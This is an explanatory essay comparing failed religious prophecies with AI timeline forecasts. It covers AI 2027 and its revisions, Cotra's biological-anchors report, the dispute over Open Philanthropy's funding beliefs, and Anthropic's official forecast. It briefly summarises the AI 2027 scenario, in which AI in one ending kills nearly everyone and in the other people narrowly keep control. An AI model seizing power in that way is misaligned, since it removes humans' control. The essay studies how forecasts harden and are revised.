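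Most Millerites gave up the date when Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, and many left the movement. A small group kept the date but decided that the sanctuary in the prophecy was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its innermost part that day to begin a new stage of his work. This group became the core of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which formally organised in 1863. In Lakatos's terms, they protected the calculation by changing an assumption about what it referred to, and no one could check the new claim by observation.

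Ellen White, the most influential founder of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, wrote in the 1850s as though the end was very near. In 1883, she answered critics who said she had been wrong by writing that "the promises and threatenings of God are alike conditional". She argued that Christ would already have come if Adventists had stayed united and finished their work after 1844.

White had some support for this in the Bible. Jonah announces, without stating any condition, that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people repent and God spares the city. In the Book of Jeremiah, God says outright that he will withdraw a threatened punishment if a nation reforms. An Adventist can therefore argue that careful readers should always have recognised an implied condition in such prophecies.

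That argument doesn't apply to the forecast of 1844, because Miller and Snow presented their dates as the result of a calculation and didn't say that the dates depended on how believers behaved. Adventist theologians mostly agree. They usually treat the dated prophecies in Daniel as unconditional and apply the "if" to promises made to ancient Israel or to the long delay since 1844. The condition is very hard to test in the case of the delay, because nobody has said how much faithfulness would be enough. Any further wait is therefore consistent with the claim that believers haven't yet done their part.

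### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people know about failed prophecies mainly through a study of a much smaller group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter arranged for observers to join the group under false pretences, and published the study as *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956.

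Festinger and his colleagues predicted that believers would try harder to win converts after such a failure if they were heavily committed and had one another's support. Giving up the belief would mean admitting that their sacrifices were pointless, while each new convert would make the belief seem more reasonable. They cited the Millerites, who were disappointed in the spring of 1844 and then preached with more energy than ever.

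In the book's account, Martin's group mostly avoided reporters before the date. No saucer came at midnight, when the rescue was due. Nearly five hours later, but before the flood was expected, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called the flood off. In effect, this added a condition to the forecast after part of it had failed, much as White's explanation did for the delay. Members then began telephoning newspapers. By the book's count, only two of the eleven who faced the failure in the Chicago area completely gave up their belief in Martin's messages. Most of those who had spent the day elsewhere, without the group's support, became less sure or gave up their beliefs.

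In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. In his account, the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and soon afterwards it broke up and stopped recruiting. Kelly also found that the researchers observing the group had invented psychic messages, and that one of them, Riecken, whom members took for a spiritual authority, later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax of the study. Even if members did behave as the book describes, we can't know what they would have done without the researchers.

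Some evidence still supports part of the original account. Martin went on receiving and publishing messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she hadn't abandoned her wider beliefs, whatever she said about the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* was probably right that a belief system can survive the failure of a specific prediction. The long public record left by Seventh-day Adventists shows this independently of the book.

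The claim that failure makes believers recruit harder has much weaker support. Other researchers had questioned it long before Kelly. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on more than a hundred members of an American church who had spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact, saying that God had been testing them, but made no particular effort to convert anyone. The Millerites preached harder after the spring of 1844, but mostly did not after October.

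The prediction in *When Prophecy Fails* may also have hardened into doctrine. It applied only to committed believers with social support, and the book's main evidence was one small group. But textbooks and popular writers have often repeated it as a general rule that people hold a belief more strongly after it is disproved.

### What separates the cases

All of these forecasts lost qualifications as people repeated them, so the differences in how they ended must come mostly from what happened afterwards. Three histories can't show which difference mattered most, especially when their outcomes were already known, but comparing them with the earlier cases narrows the possibilities.

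Open data seem to matter a good deal to whether a forecast is corrected. Anyone could count the transistors on a chip, and researchers publish estimates of global emissions every year, so neither Intel nor the developers of RCP8.5 could have hidden a large error for long. The Adventists who kept their date, however, said the event had happened in heaven, where nobody could check.

Outside critics are a less reliable check. Miller had many, including clergymen, but his followers could dismiss them as people who had never accepted the method. The critics of RCP8.5 used the same data and models as the people who relied on it, and they argued mostly about whether a label fitted. That made their criticism harder to dismiss and much easier to accept, because climate scientists could drop the label without abandoning climate science.

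A scheduled revision can fail, as the annual reviews of Britain's Ten Year Rule did. That rule stayed in force unless somebody objected. Each new round of climate modelling, however, needs a new set of scenarios, so the designers had to choose their highest scenario again and justify it to reviewers. Somebody would have had to argue for keeping RCP8.5.

The arrival of a forecast's date can quickly persuade people to give the forecast up, even when critics have failed to do so for years. Most Millerites gave up theirs when the date passed, and the approach of 1975 gave Moore a natural occasion to review his. Marx's followers never had such a date, because the doctrine of stages didn't say how long any stage would last. A date helps only if people have agreed beforehand what they should be able to see when it comes. Snow's followers had agreed that they would see Christ in the sky, so those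 who kept his date had to give up that part of the forecast to do so.

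## AI timelines in public: the case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent AI timeline, tells a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. Its dates should make it easier to judge than a doctrine without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the story, AI takes over the programming at a fictional American company early in 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that the company has superintelligence by December. In one ending, the company keeps racing China, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people narrowly keep control.

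### Why the title named one year

*AI 2027* expressed uncertainty in its foreword, which called the scenario a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". A supplement, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The term meant AI that could do the programming for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's engineers, with 30 times as many copies running as there were engineers.

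| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, a co-author | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians were later than the story's date of 2027. FutureSearch's forecasters explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that somebody still has to divide a project among many AI agents and combine the results.

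Lifland told AXRP that the scenario was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team started the first draft in early 2024. His median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the date because moving the story would have meant a lot of rewriting and 2027 was still everyone's mode, the single most likely year, or close to it. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander said that other authors had later medians and suggested treating the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

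Readers could find all this in April 2025, but mostly in supplements and a separate blog post. The authors did not add a note to the foreword until 22 November, more than seven months later. It explained that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

Some early readers objected that the title would discredit the whole argument if 2027 passed uneventfully. Lifland accepts that the name contributed to the focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. He also thinks the attention did some good, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive soon. The criticism still seems fair, because the title gives a year without any indication of how reliable the forecast is. In experiments by Graeber and colleagues, speakers already passed on what a forecast predicted far better than how reliable it was.

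### The authors' own record

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
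| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 figure is a guess based on his 2018 forecast of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His 2030 figure, from November 2020, was his median for when humanity would pass a "point of no return", which isn't the same as AGI. Even so, it is clear enough that he made his two largest revisions, of about twenty years each, by the end of 2020, before he was well known. His median then moved by only a few years in either direction.

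A sceptic could compare the later part of his record to Britain's Ten Year Rule. In December 2022 his median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away. In January 2026, three years later, it was nearly five years away. If that pattern had continued, his forecast would always have put AGI about five years off. But the rule renewed itself, while he had to announce and explain each change, and his next revision brought the date closer.

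Lifland's record includes a different kind of warning sign, apparent social influence. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them or had entered the field because they held them. In 2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but volunteered that it was at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have had good arguments, and deferring to informed colleagues can be reasonable, but Lifland mostly can't name the evidence that moved him. For his earlier move from 2050 to 2038, he suggests faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps a revised forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had been influential in the field.

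### An old mode and a new median

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The following month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier forecasting model and predicted that AI would take three to five years longer to automate coding fully. In January 2026 the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed his forecast of humanity's destruction.

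Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian* article, was more careful than most. It reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected later ones. Yet it compared 2027 with new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, which only made sense if readers ignored that qualification.

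The size of the revision depends heavily on which figures one compares:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the title against the reported 2034 | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | Start of 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Most likely year for AGI | About 2027 | 2028–29 | 1–2 years |

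The authors had pushed their dates back, but by much less than seven years. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the group's earlier most likely date with the date its new model produced when every input was set to its median. They also attributed to Kokotajlo results that used Lifland's more cautious settings, the default on the group's website. The 2034 figure probably came from those settings.

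A reporter using the same method on the day *AI 2027* came out could have compared the year in its title with Lifland's median of 2031 and reported a four-year delay, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The group accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Voss (2026) repeated the mistake after this correction, writing on 12 October 2026 in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and by then he had also shortened his timeline twice. The headline of Bug's Croatian article, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, says he predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and has now changed his mind. In the scenario, AI destroys humanity in 2030, and in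 only one of the two endings.

Critics also dropped their qualifications. In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's median was "around 2030", which implies a roughly even chance that it would. When the scenario first appeared, Marcus had called it conceivable but very unlikely to happen as described, a defensible claim about any detailed story. By November he was writing that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was", an unconditional prediction with no stated uncertainty.

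### The dispute over the model

In June 2025 another critic, writing as "titotal", published a long analysis of the model behind the scenario's dates. Much of it concerned the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

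This second assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever its length at the start. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, this takes 100 months, and if each takes 15% less, about 33. With ordinary exponential growth, the horizon never becomes infinite. titotal objected that the authors had little evidence for the accelerating curve on which their early dates depended heavily.

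Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, and paid a $500 reward. At first they said the corrections would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that they plausibly might. In July 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Peter Johnson had pointed out problems before titotal did. In May 2025, a correction in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) had moved one version's median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of its 80% range from 2039 to 2052.

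Lifland still defended the accelerating curve. He told AXRP that he now gives superexponential growth 90% of the weight. He reasons that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon, and that ordinary exponential growth can't reach one. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland agrees that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and says he chose it mainly from his own sense of how much harder tasks become as they get longer. He thought titotal was right about some of the errors but too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

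### The revisions of 2026

In April, within three months of the newspaper reports, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Their medians for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, also moved earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

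Part of the change came from new data, including results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Another part was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had required an Automated Coder to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

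*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast. Measured as the gain over working without AI, that is a rise from 1 to 19. If the gain doubles every five months, the rise takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give November 2027. Combining several methods gave Kokotajlo a median of November 2027 as well, and Lifland a median of January 2030.

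*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made explicit that its authors' forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the authors admitted that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had been leaving slowdowns out. They added the condition while their predicted dates were getting earlier, so it wasn't an excuse for a failed forecast, as such conditions often are, including the one Ellen White added for the delay in Christ's return. But it will make the forecasts harder to judge, because any serious slowdown will leave them untested.

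The largest change of the year came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes METR's finding that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its help alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Under the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, such a result had less than a 4% chance.

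Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them still thought it probably would not.

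The forecast of a superhuman researcher assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition was already in doubt, as the Indian Express noted that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported the call. Yet the update's subtitle reads "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo's public summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also left out the condition, although both kept a little doubt with "looks like" or "seems like". A year and a half earlier, *AI 2027* had also put one date in its title and the qualification in the text.

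Some people who follow the subject disagreed with them. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risks of AI very seriously, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally showed far shorter task lengths than *AI 2027* had projected, and that the gap was growing. METR's report covered only Anthropic, while Naam used little or no Anthropic data, so part of the disagreement may be about which company is typical. Naam also measured everyday work, whereas METR's main figure came from benchmarks.

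### Who believed what

AI 2027 never presented 2027 as certain, as the published probabilities show. Many newspapers reported the date as a firm prediction, then reported the revised medians as a retreat. It is much harder to establish what followers believed, because nobody seems to have surveyed them. Mowshowitz worried in November 2026 that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and not just a possibility, but he named no group that expected its members to share this view.

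Careful readers could also err towards caution. One person grading the scenario wrote that it had always been faster than the authors' mode, and an author corrected this to their *median*.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record on the tests for hardening. The original included confidence statements, which many people dropped when they repeated it. But the authors kept publishing probabilities, though not in their titles. They also revised their dates in response to contrary evidence, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, usually with stated reasons, which is strong evidence against hardening.

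The authors did not punish doubt either. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast. Critics may still have faced social pressure elsewhere. Marcus complained that the podcasts most influential in Washington promoted the scenario and refused to let him reply. Being left off a podcast is a small penalty compared with those in the earlier cases, but it could have affected which views officials heard.

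It is unclear how much anyone's actions depended on the date. Marcus claimed that the United States had built its entire national policy around the idea that AGI was imminent, and described a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as angry at having been misled. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview. None of this shows that any particular decision would have been different if the title had been "AI 2030". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted AGI within about five years, so officials had other reasons to expect it soon.

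### Few forecasts have come due

A good record of past forecasts would help people decide how much weight to give the authors' latest dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether its probabilities are reliable. Forecasts from several methods have moved earlier, but surveys, prediction markets and models still give very different dates, partly because they define AGI differently. The review recommends using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures, and agreeing on what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Such a trigger would depend on something observable, unlike the annual reviews of the Ten Year Rule.

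The end of 2027 will settle less than readers might expect from the title. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, that is substantial evidence in favour of the first forecaster, who gave it five times the probability. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second, but only by 90% to 50%, or 1.8 to 1. Ten independent misses like that would favour the second forecaster by more than 350 to 1, but the first arrival of AGI is a single event and can't provide ten independent tests.

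The scenario's smaller predictions offer more chances to check it. In April 2026 the authors judged that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. They later explained that they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, which made progress since then look slower. By November, on their reading of METR's report, AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

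## AI timelines as working assumptions inside organisations

Kokotajlo and Lifland can revise their predicted dates every few months because publishing forecasts is their job. An organisation that makes grants, lobbies governments or builds AI also needs some view of when powerful AI will arrive, but changing that view may mean changing its staff, budgets and research plans. Timelines therefore seem more likely to harden inside such organisations than inside a forecasting group.

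### Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy

In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. It asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that Open Philanthropy called her report informal, although it was 169 pages long and "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding".

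Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. By her definition, it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. She estimated when somebody could afford to train such a system, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist.

Her method compares the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative model with the number somebody could buy. Nobody knew how many operations training would take, so she weighted six guesses based on biology, called anchors.

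| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during one human childhood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network that waits years for feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
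| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, leaving 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors is right. The highest guess is ten trillion times the lowest.

The anchor with the most weight shows how she got from operations to dates. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 3 × 10³⁴ of them would have cost $300 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the number needed every two years, up to a thousandfold saving, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. By 2043 the cost would have fallen to:

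$300 quadrillion / (1,000 × 590) ≈ $510 billion

She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which gives $512 billion in 2043. Training becomes affordable on this anchor in about 2043, or slightly later because she capped spending at around 1% of national income.

Combining the anchors gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess as 18% by 2036, with a median of 2050. Her conservative estimate was 2% by 2036, with a median of 2090, and her aggressive estimate was 45%, with a median of 2040. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, summarised the report for general readers in Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, giving a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. He kept the question of affordability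 and the spread of dates, but both of his rounded figures made AI sound slightly further off.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms. She had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by roughly 30% a year, but later data showed about 200%, which halves the number of operations needed every seven or eight months. Including growth in spending and hardware, effective computation grew 10.7 times a year. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so at that pace the industry would reach 3 × 10³⁴ around 2031.

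Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, and that she expected many of them to want to change her assumptions about it. Anyone who had heard only the median would not have known which part of the forecast to doubt.

### Did the forecast control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought funding from Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the funder and the wider effective altruism movement of having held bad beliefs about AI timelines and the chance of disaster. He thought these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's views were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions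 to rest roughly on them.

Yudkowsky invited people to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, either people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that it had tolerated dissenters was not enough. The standard is demanding but reasonable, because an organisation can listen politely to people whose views never affect what it does.

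Yudkowsky posted the charge on two forums, including LessWrong, where the post was titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied there that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had probably gone to work aimed at scenarios where AI came sooner and was riskier than in the view Yudkowsky attributed to it. Many staff believed they could do more good in futures where AI came early. Shlegeris pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10% and said this view was an important reason for giving the cause such high priority.

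A funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is late can still spend mainly on preparing for early arrival. Suppose it sees an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as it would if AI came later. Early arrival then contributes 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 to the grant's expected value and late arrival contributes 0.82 × 1 = 0.82, so more than half of the value comes from early arrival, even though the funder considers it unlikely.

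In November 2021, Karnofsky's own view was that there was at least a 10% chance of arrival by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By the time of the dispute, he thought arrival by about 2031 was more than 50% likely, and he said Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in an earlier exchange. But he denied that a poor forecast implies poor decisions. While overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he had spent significant time asking what it should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy and faster spending.

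On the Effective Altruism Forum, people who had been in Oxford at the time disputed Yudkowsky's account of them. William MacAskill remembered people around Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. In a 2017 exercise run by Toby Ord, he and others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. Ord still had the forecasts, so they are good evidence about views in Oxford, but the institute didn't decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

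Two others questioned whether Cotra's forecast was bad at all. Yudkowsky's critic titotal pointed out that nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Matthew Barnett thought a median of around 2050 was still reasonable, given how much Cotra's definition requires, and gave his own median as about 2045.

Shlegeris doubted that anyone could speak coherently of what Open Philanthropy believed, because its many staff held different views and changed over time. In a reply apparently written by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, he said that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy as of 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. He doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. He also recalled being frustrated when someone from Open Philanthropy refused to give an opinion to researchers it funded,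 fearing that they would tailor their work to it. But he agreed that some communities had deferred to the organisation a lot, mostly because of its reputation for good thinking.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody needed to give orders. Researchers would know "implicitly where their bread is buttered", and those who didn't would be less likely to get funding. He also said that all the prize money in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it warned readers not to treat them as a guide to its settled tastes. The essay prizes are also rather indirect evidence of how it chose its grants.

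The evidence on publicity is more favourable to Yudkowsky. One LessWrong commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this private, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and not that it was dangerous. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's public forecasts may have given later dates than some of its advisers privately expected. A later report for Open Philanthropy by Tom Davidson, which included the effect of AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. But it was published two months after that release, so it is evidence of what researchers there were thinking but doesn't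 meet Yudkowsky's standard for public promotion.

Another objection concerns the word "doctrine", which Yudkowsky had used elsewhere for the 2050 forecast. A commenter compared the forecast to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 had a median of about 30 years left to live, and nobody would call that a doctrine of death in 2020. This is a good answer to anyone who reads a median as a fixed date, but a group can also treat a whole range of probabilities as settled. If applicants whose median was 2030 had more trouble getting funding than those whose median was 2050, the width of Cotra's range would not have helped them.

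Most of the people who defended Open Philanthropy had worked there, advised it or received its money, while Yudkowsky led an institute that had wanted more of it. Their recollections are unlikely to settle the matter, but records from before November 2022 could:

- Internal grant write-ups would show which arrival dates the case for each grant relied on.
- Rejected applications, with the reasons given, would show whether applicants with short timelines did worse than similar applicants with long ones.
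- Grantees' drafts and emails would show whether they changed what they said about timelines when they applied for money.

The last of these matters most for Yudkowsky's theory, because self-censorship by applicants would not show up in the funder's files, and an honest grant officer might never have noticed it.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events in the world. Around January 2025 she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, though for a less demanding milestone.

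Kokotajlo had reached a similar date much earlier. He changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match, since the same model could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that they still played a central part.

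On the evidence so far, Cotra's forecast looks more like an influential estimate than a doctrine. Cotra stated prominently how confident she was in it and revised it within two years, and the people in charge also planned for earlier dates. It is unclear whether the forecast meets the third test for hardening, because nobody has shown whether disagreeing with it cost applicants money.

### Anthropic's official date

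In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in its AI policy advice to the White House's science and technology office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt examined the statement later that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

The company defined powerful AI first by its intellect, "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" in most fields, from biology and mathematics to engineering and computer science. It cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which sets out further requirements:

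- The system can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, including the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei's short description was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

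The forecast was firmer than the essay it cited. In October 2024 Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and had assumed for the purposes of the essay that it would come fairly soon. By March the company "expected" it, in a sentence that left out the possibility of a long delay. Amodei may have become more confident for good reasons, since AI had improved in the meantime. But a government official who read the statement would have thought the essay already contained the firmer forecast. MacKenzie's certainty trough doesn't explain this well either, because Amodei both wrote the essay and led the company that dropped its caveat.

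Anthropic's statement gave no probability. Greenblatt assumed that the company meant about 50%, because "we expect" suggests a higher probability but elsewhere the company had said only that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. His own estimate was about 6%. Based on METR's existing trend, he expected AI at the end of 2026 to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 16 hours. He calculated that AI would need to automate nearly all research engineering by December 2026 to meet Anthropic's date with reasonably steady progress.

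Greenblatt also looked for earlier predictions to use as a check. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt thought the first prediction had not come true but considered it a poor measure, since Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster at a time when it was probably already writing most of their code.

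His argument from trends is now weaker, because the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic began in October 2025, about when he was writing. A forecast that looked very unlikely on the old trend is more likely on the new one, though METR's finding doesn't show that powerful AI will arrive within months.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. By November 2026, with the forecast period under way, Amodei was calling for a voluntary slowdown in AI development, which does not suggest he had stopped expecting powerful AI soon. If companies slow down and the date passes without powerful AI, Anthropic could say that its forecast had assumed development at full speed. The sentence it sent to the White House contained no such condition, so this defence would be much more convincing if the company stated it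 before the date passed.

Greenblatt proposed a test that doesn't depend on the company's interpretation. He would call the forecast false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly couldn't do any of three things: carry out AI research without human help, take over the remote scientific work of almost any single company in most fields, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The first should be the easiest to judge, at least for people at AI companies.

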